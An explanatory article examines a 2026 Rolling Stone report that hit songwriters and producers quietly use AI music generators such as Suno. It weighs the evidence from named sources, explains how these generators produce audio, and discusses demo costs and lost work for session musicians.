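# Hidden use of AI music generators by hit songwriters and producers: the March 2026 Rolling Stone report and its evidence

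## What Rolling Stone reported and who said it

In March 2026, Rolling Stone reported that leading songwriters and record producers widely use AI music generators but keep quiet about it because they fear a public backlash. A music generator is an AI system that turns a written description, lyrics or an uploaded recording into finished audio with instruments and singing. Suno and Udio are the best known. WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, described two people at Suno's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who made an Afrobeat track without playing any instruments. They typed in a style, two instruments and a tempo, then refined the resulting track with editing tools.

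Many amateurs use AI music generators openly. Rolling Stone reported on professionals, and the most contentious part of its report is hidden use, in which a generator contributes to a released song without the knowledge of listeners and often of the record label. *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"*, an account of the magazine's research by the AI news site The Decoder, makes the strong claim that top producers and songwriters use the technology on a massive scale and that "don't ask, don't tell" has become the norm among them. Four music professionals speak by name, Lauren Christy, Michelle Lewis, Young Guru and David Baron. They have different jobs, and what each is in a position to know depends a good deal on the job.

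### Who makes a record, and who owns it

A songwriter writes the words and the music. A producer directs the recording by choosing the sounds, coaching the performers and deciding when a take is good enough. In hip-hop and much of pop, the producer also makes the backing track before a rapper or singer arrives, and so often counts as one of the songwriters. An engineer runs the equipment and balances the sound. The label pays for the recording or buys it, then markets it and usually owns it. Universal, Sony and Warner dominate the label business. Songwriters tend to have a separate company, the publisher, which finds artists for their songs and collects what the songs earn.

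Many songwriters do not perform the songs they write. They sell a song with a demo, a trial recording that shows an artist, label or publisher what it could sound like. The Verge's *Ai music suno udio art lawsuit* (2026), a running file of the site's music coverage, describes this process in Nashville, where hundreds of writing sessions take place each day. The writers pitch their demo to a publisher, who shares it with labels and managers, who may play it for the artist. An artist who likes the song usually re-records it from scratch, so the public seldom hears the demo. The demo still has to sound convincing, and writers who could not play and sing everything themselves have traditionally hired people who could.

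The law treats a song as two pieces of property. The *composition* is the words and music, whoever performs them. The *recording*, or master, is one captured performance. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and released it in 1974; Whitney Houston's 1992 version is a second recording of the same composition. When an American radio station broadcasts Houston's version, only the owners of Parton's composition earn a royalty, because US law grants none to recordings for ordinary radio play. When someone streams it, the owners of both earn royalties. The Verge reports that Apple Music's optional AI labels follow the same division, with one tag for generated sound and another for generated lyrics and other parts of the composition.

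A sample is a piece of an old record that a producer reuses in a new one. It contains part of a recording and usually part of a composition, so the producer needs permission from the owners of each. Musicians call this permission clearance. The Ringer (2023), in a feature on people who hunt for uncleared samples, described clearance as complicated and costly. The owners may want a fee, a share of the new song, or both.

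Generators matter to professionals partly because of these arrangements. A co-writer can claim part of the composition, a demo singer charges a fee, and the owners of an old soul record can refuse to license it. A songwriter or producer who uses a generator instead avoids all of this, at least in theory.

### The four named sources

Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears, is the only one of the four whose own use of AI is described in The Decoder's account. When a "big star" texted asking for songs, Christy put lyrics and chords into an AI system and almost immediately sent back a polished demo, which the star wanted to record. This is good evidence that at least one established writer uses a generator in routine work, but it concerns only a demo. Neither the star nor the song is named, and nothing in the account shows that the song was released or that any generated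 audio was kept on a release. Christy's other comment, "The train has left the station", is an opinion about the industry as a whole.

Michelle Lewis, whose songs Cher and Hilary Duff have recorded, is a co-founder of Songwriters of North America, which campaigns on behalf of writers. She says writers in Nashville and Los Angeles feed lyrics and chords to tools like Suno and get fully arranged demos back. In private, according to Lewis, they call the result "kind of awesome" because they can write alone, keep the whole copyright and avoid paying a producer. The Verge also credits her with telling Rolling Stone that nobody wants to admit to using AI. Because she runs a songwriters' group, she is well placed to know what songwriters say among themselves. Her bleaker remarks, such as that "no one's working", are what one would expect from an advocate for writers. Her report that many of them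 like the tools is somewhat easier to believe because it helps her cause less.

Young Guru, a producer and for many years Jay-Z's sound engineer, puts the share of sample-based hip-hop that now uses AI-generated funk and soul in place of old records at "more than half". This is his impression of a whole genre, and The Decoder presents it more firmly than Rolling Stone did. Rolling Stone, as quoted by The Verge, writes that Guru "guesses". The Decoder writes that he "estimates", and one of its subheadings describes more than half of sample-based hip-hop *tracks* as reportedly AI-generated. That is a different claim, because a track with a rapper's own verse over a generated two-bar loop is only partly AI-generated.

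David Baron, a producer, is convinced that AI-generated music has already reached the Billboard charts, the main American rankings of popular songs. The Decoder names no songs and gives no reason for his belief. The literal claim is hardly in doubt, since a few openly AI-made acts appeared on Billboard's smaller charts in 2025. They included Xania Monet, an R&B singer whose voice and music are AI-generated and whose lyrics are written by a human, Telisha Jones. Baron presumably means songs whose makers haven't disclosed their use of AI, and his claim about those is a professional's hunch, perhaps a well-informed one.

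In this account, none of the four describes secretly putting generated audio on a hit. The testimony on hidden use is second-hand, and the one first-hand story is about a demo. This weakens the report less than it may seem to, because people who hide their use have every reason not to admit it under their own names, and a reporter who looks for them will mostly find colleagues who have heard things. Several other statements in The Decoder's account have no named speaker, including the claim that the major labels lack reliable detection software and rely on an "honor system".

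### Where the Ozempic comparison came from

In a January 2026 interview with the Guardian, Mikey Shulman, co-founder and chief executive of Suno, argued that most people do not enjoy most of the time they spend making music, and will admit this one-on-one. According to Simpson's *We're the Ozempic of the music industry*, Shulman also said that others had compared Suno to Ozempic: "everybody is on it and nobody wants to talk about it." Ozempic is a brand of semaglutide, a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight, and celebrities in particular have a reputation for taking it without saying so.

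None of the coverage names the person who first made the Ozempic comparison. Shulman, the head of the company that sells the tool, made it public, and headlines then left out that he was repeating someone else. The headline of Simpson's article reads "We're the Ozempic of the music industry". VICE's *Will AI Be to Music What Ozempic Is to Weight Loss?* attributes to the startup itself the claim that this is already happening. By the time of the Rolling Stone report, The Decoder's headline credited the comparison to "insiders", although its article correctly traces the words to Shulman. The phrase was still in use in October, when the Irish Times ran the opinion column *AI music has become 'the Ozempic of the industry'* (Walshe, 2026) under a headline that adds, outside the quotation marks, that everyone is on it.

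Shulman may well have been repeating an honest remark, but he also had a business to promote. In late February Suno announced annual recurring revenue of $300 million and two million paying subscribers, according to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*. A professional who hears that all the competition already uses Suno and feels awkward about it has a reason to subscribe and to feel less awkward about doing so.

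The comparison contains two claims, that use is wide and that users keep silent about it. The second makes the first hard to disprove, because if nobody talks, a shortage of witnesses isn't evidence against wide use. *AI Music Is An Abomination*, a polemic on the music-business site Ari's Take, challenges this by asking why, if generators really are in every pop and R&B session, no songwriter or producer who is not paid by Suno talks about it with pride. The essay answers that they must be ashamed, which accepts that they are silent and comes close to accepting that they use the generators.

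Both halves of the phrase are literally false. The producer Jack Antonoff has publicly denounced generated music, and Ari's Take cites him as someone who clearly doesn't use it. Christy talked to Rolling Stone on the record, and the singer Teddy Swims admitted to using AI and drew heavy criticism for it. The weaker claim that many professionals use generators and few say so is much more plausible. MusicRadar has run a feature on electronic music with both of the phrase's claims in its headline, so the impression is not confined to Nashville or hip-hop.

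The comparison with Ozempic fits the use of AI music generators poorly in a few ways. A person either takes Ozempic or does not, whereas "on it" could describe a writer who generates one demo a year, a producer who cuts up generated samples every day, or a song whose entire audio came from Suno. Weight loss is visible, so friends can at least speculate, but with a finished song it is impossible to know who is using the platform, according to the line under Walshe's headline. The most important difference is probably the effect on other people. A patient's prescription is a private medical matter and doesn't reduce anyone's fee. A song has credits, contracts and co-owners, the musicians whom a generator replaces never agreed to anything, and keeping quiet about where a recording came from may mislead a label that is paying for it.

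### Use, silence and harm

Rolling Stone's findings, as The Decoder describes them, fall into three groups, and each could be true or false regardless of whether the others are.

The claims about use cover two practices that are easy to confuse. A songwriter who makes a demo with a generator may leave no generated sound on the released record, because the artist records the song again. Christy's story and Lewis's reports describe this practice. A hip-hop producer who builds a track on a generated sample does leave generated sound on the finished master. Young Guru's guess is about this second practice, and Baron's belief is also about released music. These two statements bear most directly on hidden use but have the least evidence to support them. Settling how common either practice is would require counts that separate generators from the many simpler AI tools musicians use, such as software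 that cleans up noisy recordings.

According to the report, professionals keep quiet about using AI music generators because they fear the public's reaction. But a songwriter might have other reasons, such as doubt about whether anyone can own the copyright in generated material, or concern about their label. Simpson notes that at the time of Shulman's interview, Suno had a licensing deal with Warner but was still in litigation with the other major labels. A writer with a Universal or Sony contract who praised Suno in public would therefore have been praising that company's opponent in a lawsuit.

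The claims about harm are that session musicians and studio assistants get fewer jobs, that second-tier writers are losing their livelihoods, and that the market for production music, the ready-made background music that smaller television productions license cheaply, is practically "toast". These harms don't depend on secrecy, since a singer who used to record demos loses the fee whether or not the songwriter admits to using Suno. Lewis, who also works in children's animation, calls that market "low-hanging fruit" for AI and says nobody is working, but a cut in the number of shows would also leave composers idle, so the lack of work doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

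## How a music generator turns words and rough recordings into a finished track

The AI system that turned Lauren Christy's lyrics and chords into a polished demo produced several million numbers, because digital audio is a list of measurements of a sound wave. Engineers call each measurement a sample, not to be confused with the samples that hip-hop producers take from old records. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Suno's chief executive gives the rate as 48,000 measurements a second. At that rate, three minutes of music takes 8.64 million measurements, or twice as many in stereo.

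A model could predict these numbers one after another, but that would be far too slow, so nearly all generators compress the audio first. Shulman says Suno's founders initially thought their idea was too hard, because they estimated that good music needed a model a couple of orders of magnitude beyond what was feasible. They started out building software that analysed audio instead, then found a much more efficient way to compress sound.

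### Sound into tokens and back

A pair of neural networks, called a codec, compresses the audio. The encoder turns a recording into a short sequence of codes, and the decoder turns the codes back into sound. Engineers train the pair on real recordings until the output closely resembles the input. Each code, called a token, comes from a fixed list, like a word in a dictionary.

The codec in MusicGen, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has published specifications, and *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) uses it as a worked example. The codec takes single-channel audio at 32,000 measurements a second and cuts it into frames of 640 measurements, which gives 50 frames a second. It describes each frame with four tokens, each from a list of 2,048 entries, so one second of audio takes 200 tokens and a 30-second clip takes 6,000.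 A three-minute song would take 36,000 tokens, compared with 5.76 million raw measurements.

The four tokens of a frame are successive corrections. The codec picks the entry closest to the frame, subtracts it, picks the entry from a second list that is closest to the remainder, and so on. One could describe the number 7.38 the same way, as 7, plus 0.4, minus 0.02. The technical name is residual vector quantization. *Shao* (2026), a paper on scaling up this kind of model, writes it as a sum:

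$$z \approx q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_{N-1}$$

Here $z$ is the encoder's description of the sound, $N$ is the number of lists, and each $q$ is the entry the codec picked from one list. The early terms describe most of the sound. If the last ones are missing, the decoder produces a coarser but still recognizable version.

Using fewer tokens reduces the computation needed to generate a long song but usually lowers the sound quality. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system that Modrzejewski and colleagues describe, uses 25 tokens per second, or 4,500 for three minutes. Its designers trained those tokens to preserve the words and pitches, and a second model fills in the rest of the sound. Decoders never reconstruct audio perfectly, and detection software can look for the traces they leave.

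### Autoregression and diffusion

Once music is a sequence of tokens, a model can learn to continue it much as a chatbot continues a sentence. This is autoregression. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the user's instructions $c$ and all the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole song is the product of these:

$$p(u_1,\dots,u_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1},c)$$

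In training, an algorithm runs the model on real recordings, represented as tokens, and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To generate music, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. MusicGen saves time by predicting four tokens at each step, one from each list, with each list one step behind the previous one. Three minutes of music would then take 9,003 steps instead of 36,000.

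Diffusion works on the whole excerpt at once. In training, engineers mix random noise into a compressed recording, and a network learns to predict the noise:

$$h_t=\alpha_t h_0+\sigma_t\varepsilon$$

The clean recording is $h_0$, the noise is $\varepsilon$, and the two weights set how much of each goes into the mixture. To generate a track, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step until music is left. A longer song doesn't need more steps, but each step takes more computation. Many diffusion systems compute each step with and without the user's prompt and exaggerate the difference. This makes the result fit the prompt better but reduces variety.

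Shulman says Suno chose autoregression because it wanted to generate whole songs. Its first clips lasted 12.5 seconds, while most technologies at the time produced 10 or 12 seconds of much cleaner audio. Suno accepted the worse sound, which Shulman says was bad enough that anyone could recognize a Suno song within a second. The company reasoned that a song tells a story over about three minutes, and that listeners would forgive a dull recording more readily than an incomplete song.

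This was a sensible reason at the time, but diffusion models can now generate full-length songs too, so it doesn't show that autoregression is the better method. Modrzejewski and colleagues know of one comparison that held the training data and architecture fixed, and neither approach was better overall. Several newer systems combine the two, using an autoregressive model to plan the structure and words and a diffusion model to render the sound. Suno may also combine them, but it has published no technical description of its current model.

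Suno uses a language model to process the user's prompt before it reaches the music model. If the user asks for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, an example Shulman's interviewer suggested, the language model writes lyrics about a road trip and expands "'90s hip-hop" into more detailed style cues. The music model then turns the lyrics and cues into sound. Suno doesn't build the concepts of notes or instruments into the music model because, Shulman argues, a model built around only twelve tones would never produce any others.

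Suno then trains its models further on data about which songs its users prefer. Shulman considers this data and research more important than model size, and says the models are fairly small, which also makes them fast. As a result of this training, the models largely reflect the taste of Suno's users, most of whom are amateurs.

### What a songwriter can control

Someone trying to sell a song needs the generator to keep the words, melody and chords unchanged and supply only the performance, while a hobbyist can enjoy whatever it produces.

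Lyrics are the oldest of these controls. Suno's models accepted users' own lyrics even before the company released the models to the public, but they didn't always sing the words they were given. The current version, v6, came out on 9 September 2026 and can change one word or one line without rebuilding the song, as Shulman wrote in *Introducing v6* (2026).

A rough recording gives the model much more information than text does. If a songwriter sings over a guitar into a phone and uploads the file, the encoder turns it into the same kind of codes that the generator produces. An autoregressive model can take these codes as the opening of a sequence and continue it, and a diffusion model can take them as an extra input beside the text. Rearranging the song is harder than continuing it, because the model has to keep the tune while changing the sound. Suno's modes for this are Remix and Cover.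 Suno's *Remix the holiday classics* (2026), a release note of 2 December, describes a seasonal feature that works the same way. Users can turn "Jingle Bells" into pop punk, or keep its melody and write new words.

Neither a text prompt nor a recording specifies the notes exactly. Since 4 November 2026, paying subscribers can also start from a MIDI file, a format from the 1980s that stores notes and their timing but no sound. A writer can ask for a string quartet that plays the part as written. In *Start Songs with MIDI* (2026), Suno calls this much more precise than any other way of creating on the service. At launch, however, the feature ran only on v6-wild, a variant that Suno describes as less predictable, so how closely it follows the notes is uncertain until someone measures it.

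Producers also want stems, the separate parts of a recording, such as the drums or the lead vocal. Shulman says Suno's models don't distinguish vocals from instruments. If that is still so, stems must come from a second program that separates the finished mix, and Suno lists Stem Separation among its products. A producer with stems can discard the generated vocal and keep the bass line. Shulman claims to "just know" that many charting tracks contain such Suno-generated parts, but he names none.

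Suno Studio, released in September 2025 according to Scientific American, lets users edit generated tracks by hand. It is a digital audio workstation, the type of program producers use to assemble most records. It can also generate an instrument track that matches the style, key and tempo of existing music. Studio 2.0 added MIDI support and effects plug-ins in August 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI 编曲控制台 Suno Studio 2.0 发布* (2026), described the update as a step from a simple audio editor toward a real workstation.

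With v6, users can also edit a song by describing the change they want. They can ask for a gospel choir in the chorus and keep everything else, or have the software isolate a guitar riff from 45 seconds into a song and build a beat around it, much as a hip-hop producer samples an old record. One published technique for such edits blanks out the tokens of a section and has a model fill the gap from the music on either side, though Suno hasn't disclosed its own method. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, argues that Suno designed these features for people who already make music, and these examples support that reading.

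The last control is the voice. Since March 2026, Suno's Voices feature has let subscribers generate songs with an AI version of their own voice. A singer-songwriter can hear a full production that sounds like them singing, without recording the vocals.

### What the tools still do badly

Professionals who don't disclose that they use a tool don't discuss its faults either, so the better evidence of those faults comes from Suno and from researchers. Shulman calls the product "still very crude".

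Timing has been one problem. Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026), a release note of 8 October, announces better detection of the first beat in a clip, a change prompted by user feedback. Suno promises that users will have less aligning to do by hand, especially with clips that have no rhythm section, such as unaccompanied vocals. Before then, producers evidently had to make a good many manual adjustments to place a generated vocal over a drum track, and they presumably still have to make some.

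Quality also varies by genre. Shulman says Suno is very good at country and pop, he suspects because they are more formulaic. This fits Michelle Lewis's account, since the writers she describes work in Nashville and Los Angeles. In other genres, Suno makes "a lot of bad music", though users who keep trying occasionally get something excellent. This unevenness is less of an obstacle in hip-hop, because a producer who needs two good bars of imitation soul can throw away the rest.

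Strong compression damages the sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues list losses in high frequencies, in phase (the alignment of sound waves with each other) and in the stereo image. A publisher playing a demo on a phone is unlikely to notice these losses, but an engineer mixing a master for release might. This gives professionals a practical reason to re-record generated parts even if nobody objects to AI.

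Edits can disturb music that should stay the same. One method runs a diffusion model backwards from a recording to find the noise that would have produced it, then generates again from that noise with new instructions. Small errors accumulate during the backward pass. Other methods avoid that pass, but any edit still has to change what the user asked for and preserve the rest.

It is hard to tell how fast music generators are improving. The usual automatic score, the Fréchet Audio Distance, compares the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones, but correlates only weakly with listeners' preferences. Researchers have no standard test for full songs with lyrics. Shulman concedes that even Suno's own preference tests poorly predict how much users will like a new model.

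Digimuziek's *Suno v6* (2026), a post on a small Dutch blog, warns that users have to relearn how to write prompts for the new version. Suno is retiring its older models, so a songwriter who has learned to get a certain sound from one of them will not be able to keep using it.

### Suno and its rivals in late 2026

The retirement was a condition of Suno's November 2025 settlement with Warner, which resolved one of several lawsuits over training data. Suno developed v6 with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, but as Constantin points out, it hasn't disclosed which recordings it trained on. Subscribers get v6 and v6-wild, and everyone gets the smaller v6-mini. When Rolling Stone published its report in March, Suno users had an earlier generation, so judgments about sound quality from that time may already be out of date. TechRadar's *Great music is made by people* reports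 that Suno announced download limits in August to stop users from flooding streaming services.

Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion the previous November, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). It has not published new revenue or subscriber figures since February. More than 100 million people have tried at least the free version. These numbers are little evidence of what hit songwriters do. Shulman reports that 90 percent of the people who use Suno on a given day make something, mostly for the pleasure of making it. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, found uses that ranged from birthday songs to hospice tributes, and doubted whether they can support a lasting business.

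Udio had about 25 employees in early 2026. After it settled with Universal, it blocked users from downloading their own tracks, and many left, as the Associated Press reported in WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry*. A songwriter has little use for a demo that can't be downloaded. Google offers a competing model, Lyria 3, and Shulman expects Google to outspend Suno and probably to catch up in model quality. ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic speech, also generates music. In November it was in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs in early talks to raise at $33B valuation, report says* (2026), though most of that value presumably rests on speech. Open models can also generate full songs with vocals, and a producer who runs one on a private computer leaves no account or download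 history with any company.

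## How songwriters use generators for demos, and who loses the work

Until about 2024, a Nashville songwriter who wanted a professional demo had to hire someone to make it. A writing session usually ends with a work tape, a rough recording of one voice and a guitar. The writers took this to a producer, known locally as a "track guy", who programmed the drums, played the other instruments and found a demo singer if nobody in the room sang well enough. For a fuller sound, they could book a studio and several session musicians at demo scale, a lower rate than musicians get for recordings meant for release. The track guy's price is $500 to $1,000 a song, according to Charlie Harding's December 2025 feature for The Verge, which also appears online as Digitpatrox's *The future of country music is here, and it's AI*.

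With a generator, writers can go straight from the work tape to the pitch. Harding describes a session in which Patrick Irwin, Sam Fink and Duane Deerweater had a phone recording of a new song with just guitar and vocals. One of them uploaded it to Suno and typed a few style words, including "90s country" and "story telling". Thirty seconds later they had two demos with drums, electric guitars, bass and backing harmonies. Writers still mostly supply their own words and tunes because they find Suno's lyrics too clichéd.

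Lauren Christy's exchange with the "big star" went much the same way, except that she gave the AI lyrics and chords. Speed probably mattered as much as price. A star who texts one writer for songs may well have texted others, and a writer who needs a week to book a singer and a studio could miss the chance. Maggie Reaves, a Nashville writer with publishing deals at Dream 3 and Kobalt, told Harding that she had one day to come up with something for a major artist, so she wrote a song and "threw it in Suno". She said her publisher called the result perfect and told her it would go straight to the artist.

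Reaves and Irwin supply names and details for the Nashville part of Michelle Lewis's account, but the evidence for the Los Angeles part is still mostly her own word.

Each attempt takes thirty seconds, but a usable demo can take many attempts. In RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City*, a part-time Nashville songwriter describes uploading a rough demo and asking Suno for a dark, soulful indie country version. One result sounded like a hit single until a hideous drum sound came in at the second verse. Others had discordant moments or no emotion. The songwriter kept two versions, downloaded their stems and combined the best parts at home.

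Professionals disagree about how good these demos sound. Harding finds the voices grainy and too perfectly in tune, and compares the overall sound to a dated MP3. Reaves considers about 70 percent of what she gets good enough to play in a car, where traffic noise covers the flaws. Christy told Rolling Stone about a singer who heard an AI demo and complained, according to The Decoder, "I hate this robot. She's singing it better than I am." Both views may be right, since a demo only has to sell the song and a grainy recording can still contain an impressive performance.

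Some writers also convert the voice on a demo into the voice of the star they are pitching to. In Countrytown's *Niko Moon Confirms AI Is Being Heavily Utilised Amongst Nashville Songwriters*, the country musician Niko Moon says that one of the writers sings the demo and software then changes the voice to that of, say, Jelly Roll or Morgan Wallen. Moon, who had heard about this from others, thinks it could help artists choose better songs because they can hear how they would sound singing them. Dustin Lynch's manager confirmed to Harding that Lynch gets such pitches.

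WNXP's *AI music platform launched in Nashville puts songwriters in control* reports that altered demo voices came up repeatedly, but that no one would discuss them on the record. One reason may be that Tennessee bans unauthorized AI imitation of a performer's voice, although it is unclear whether anyone would enforce the ban over a demo pitched privately to that performer.

### What a writer saves on one song

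Michael McFarland, a Cleveland musician who works with songwriters in Nashville, gives a slightly lower price than Harding for a studio demo. In WYSU's *Northeast Ohio musicians grapple with pros and cons of AI*, he says a writer would spend $400 to $800 on someone at a studio to play the guitars, record the vocals, program the drums and arrange the song. Reaves pays $96 a year for Suno, so one demo at McFarland's price would cost as much as roughly four to eight years of her subscription.

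Reaves writes about 200 songs a year and used to save up to have some of them made into demos at $500 each. With Suno, a demo costs her 48 cents. She never had the $100,000 it would have cost to have all 200 made the old way. If, hypothetically, she used to pay for ten a year and now makes all 200 with Suno, she saves about $4,900 and Nashville's track guys lose ten jobs. The other 190 demos would not have been made before, so nobody loses a fee over them. A count of AI demos, if one existed, would therefore greatly overstate the lost work. Harding also reports that publishers put old, forgotten songs from their catalogs through Suno to look for new angles, and few of those songs would have justified a studio session.

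Lewis's list of savings includes both the producer's fee and the share of the composition that goes to a producer who counts as a co-writer. A producer who makes a demo for a flat fee normally has no claim to the song, so writers tend to give the producer either cash or a share of the song.

Suppose that a song earns $60,000 in composition royalties over its lifetime. This figure is invented, as are the odds below. A writer who splits the song equally with a producer gets $30,000, whereas one who writes alone and uses a generator keeps the full $60,000. Most songs earn nothing, however, so the real cost of giving away a share depends on the song's chances. Let $F$ be the producer's fee, $s$ the share a producer would take instead, $R$ the royalties of a successful song, and $p$ the chance of success. Giving away the share is cheaper on average than paying the fee when

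$$s \, p \, R < F$$

A half share costs the writer as much on average as a $500 fee if the song has a 1 in 60 chance. A beginner whose song has a 1 in 200 chance gives up only $150 on average, so a producer who will work for a share costs less than one who charges the fee. A writer with a 1 in 10 chance gives up $3,000. On these numbers, a generator mainly saves beginners the fee and established writers like Christy the split.

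The calculation leaves out what the producer adds. If a good producer's ideas and contacts double a song's chances, owning half of that song is worth as much as owning all of a song written alone. The calculation also assumes the writer can own every part of a song that a generator helped to make, which copyright law may not allow.

### What the finished record keeps

On 17 July 2026, the country singer Joe Nichols released "Say La V", a song he had received as an AI demo. Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools* recounts the story from an interview Nichols gave to Taste of Country. Brett Warren, Jason Sellers and Lance Miller wrote the song as a joke, without AI, then used Suno to make the demo. Nichols sent it back, calling it "Too pop!", but he kept humming the melody and eventually recorded a version meant to be more country.

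If Nichols and his musicians recorded everything from scratch, as his account suggests, the released master of "Say La V" contains no generated audio for software or a listener to detect. Records don't usually credit the people who sang and played on the demo, as a reader pointed out in the comments under the article, so missing names wouldn't reveal the use of a generator either. The public knows how the song began only because Nichols talked about it.

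Hiding an AI demo from the music business is harder. The songwriter in RealClearBooks attended a pitch meeting where several demos had plainly come from Suno, and a man in the audience muttered that he had recognized one in about ten seconds. But a song may pass through a publisher, a label and a manager before it reaches the singer. Nichols says, without naming anyone, that singers who deny using AI are "lying through their teeth", then adds that some may not know they have used it. His second remark is quite plausible, because an artist who gets a good demo has little reason to ask who sang it.

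Re-recording a song removes the sound of the demo but can leave its ideas in place. Suno gave the songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay a minor chord for the bridge, a last chorus one octave higher, new backing vocals at the end and mandolin parts for the choruses. A human band could play all of these on the final record. The songwriter then muted the AI singer, recorded a new vocal over the generated instruments, and thought that hearing the AI arrangement first had improved the performance. Singers usually learn a song from its demo, so they can easily pick up its phrasing, such as which words to hold and where to breathe. The essay also mentions a touring guitarist who doubted he could play as well as the AI guitar track a client had sent him as a reference.

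The melody matters most, because it is part of the composition. Jacob Durrett, a producer at the Nashville company Big Loud, told Harding that Suno can turn a rough guitar idea into several melodies and complete songs in any genre. If a writer keeps one of those melodies, part of the composition is AI-generated, even if the song is re-recorded. Reaves wonders what the protocol is if an artist uses a lead line generated by Suno, and nobody appears to have established one.

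"Say La V" seems close to the harmless end of this range. According to Nichols, the writers had the melody before they opened the generator, and he disliked the style it gave the song. Saving Country Music says the released version still sounds "pretty pop", so a little of the demo may have survived.

### Who loses the work

Songwriters who use generators for demos save fees that singers, guitarists and track guys might have earned. Ian Fitchuk, who produced Kacey Musgraves's album *Golden Hour*, told Harding that there "used to be a whole world" of musicians who earned six figures from demo sessions alone. The songwriter Trannie Anderson calls Suno "the final nail in the coffin" for the demo studios. Both remarks imply that the business was shrinking before Suno arrived, presumably because a track guy with a computer had already replaced a roomful of players. Wilkins, in *The Country Music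 Industry Has Discovered That AI Can Crank Out Hits*, treats AI as the latest of many efficiency drives in country music. An earlier example was the A-Team, a group of reliable Nashville session musicians whom producers hired repeatedly to get the most out of their studio time.

McFarland gives the most specific account of lost work. He used to earn money making demos for other writers, but he told WYSU in early 2026 that he hadn't had a single project in six months. He blames AI, and says working producers and demo singers are losing income. His explanation fits the prices, but freelancers have bad half-years for many reasons, and his account alone doesn't establish that AI caused this one. McFarland also sometimes uses Suno himself, to hear how a song would sound in another genre. This overlap is probably typical, since Harding says most people in Nashville have several jobs. Someone who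 saves $500 as a songwriter may therefore also lose $500 as a track guy.

The Decoder gives no figure for the claim about studio assistants, but the mechanism is simple. Assistants set up microphones and run recording sessions, and a demo generated on a website doesn't require either task.

*Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), a Moises and Water & Music survey of 1,525 musicians from November and December 2025, comes closest to measuring the lost work. Of the 1,021 who had used AI for their music in the past year, about 20 percent, or some 200 people, said it had helped them spend less on studio time or session musicians. The survey didn't measure how much less, and it combined studios and musicians in one answer. It also covered every kind of AI tool, so some of the savings may have come from software that cleans up or mixes home recordings rather than from generators.

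The same survey found little sign of falling incomes. Among the 983 respondents who earn money from music, 26 percent said AI had raised their income, 56 percent saw no change, and fewer than 4 percent said it had lowered it. Moises and Water & Music conclude that the collapse many people feared hasn't happened. This is reassuring about the respondents, but about 80 percent of the sample came from the users and followers of Moises, a company that sells AI tools to musicians. Demo singers who have lost their clients to Suno are unlikely to be in that group. Session musicians did take part, but the published results don't include a separate income figure for them, which would have been far more informative than the average.

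British surveys give a much darker picture, although they mostly measure worry. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,630 members of PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers. It found that 79 percent were worried about competition from AI music, five points more than in 2023, and 76 percent agreed AI could harm creators' livelihoods. The ISM, a professional body for musicians, found that 73 percent of musicians believed unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living, according to *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (Complete Music Update, 2026). Both organizations published in January, hoping to influence the plans on AI and copyright that the government was due to announce shortly afterward. Musicians may be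 right to worry, but these percentages don't measure how many sessions have disappeared.

The ISM's report also claims that one in three creative jobs is at risk. It draws on more than 10,000 creators in music, writing, photography, art and performance. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World?*, they described lost work and falling income. Lost commissions among illustrators, however, are not evidence that demo singers are losing work.

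The most quoted figure is a forecast from a December 2024 study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, which put 24 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. SCGC (2024), a Canadian guild of screen composers, explains that the study assumes unchanged regulation and combines the money AI companies don't pay for the works they train on with the income creators lose when generated music replaces theirs. Only the second kind of loss involves lost work. Since then, Suno and Udio have signed licensing deals with some of the major labels, which could reduce the first kind if the money reaches creators. GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* quotes CISAC's chair as saying that generative AI had taken the sector into "uncharted territory", which is a good reason to treat the 24 percent as a rough estimate.

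The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents professional musicians in the United States and Canada, does not appear to have counted the sessions lost to AI generators. In June 2026 it sued Universal and Warner, alleging that the labels licensed recordings to AI companies without paying or crediting the musicians who played on them. The labels reply that their agreement with the union doesn't cover payments for AI, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*. On its campaign site, *Human Made Human Paid*, the union asks for consent, credit and pay when AI companies use musicians' work. These demands would bring money to musicians whose recordings are used as training data, but would do little for a guitarist who is no longer being hired.

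Songwriters may have less to fear. Tiffany Red, a Grammy-winning songwriter who runs an advocacy group for music creators, told Planet Money that she knows no good songwriter who is afraid of losing the job to AI. She is worried about who gets the licensing money. Her view doesn't conflict with McFarland's empty calendar, because he was paid to record songs, not write them.

### Production music

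Composers of production music are more exposed to AI generators than demo musicians are. An AI demo usually leads to a human recording if the song succeeds, so singers and players may still get work. But a television producer or advertiser who needs thirty seconds of cheerful ukulele can use a generated track without re-recording it, and few viewers will notice who made it.

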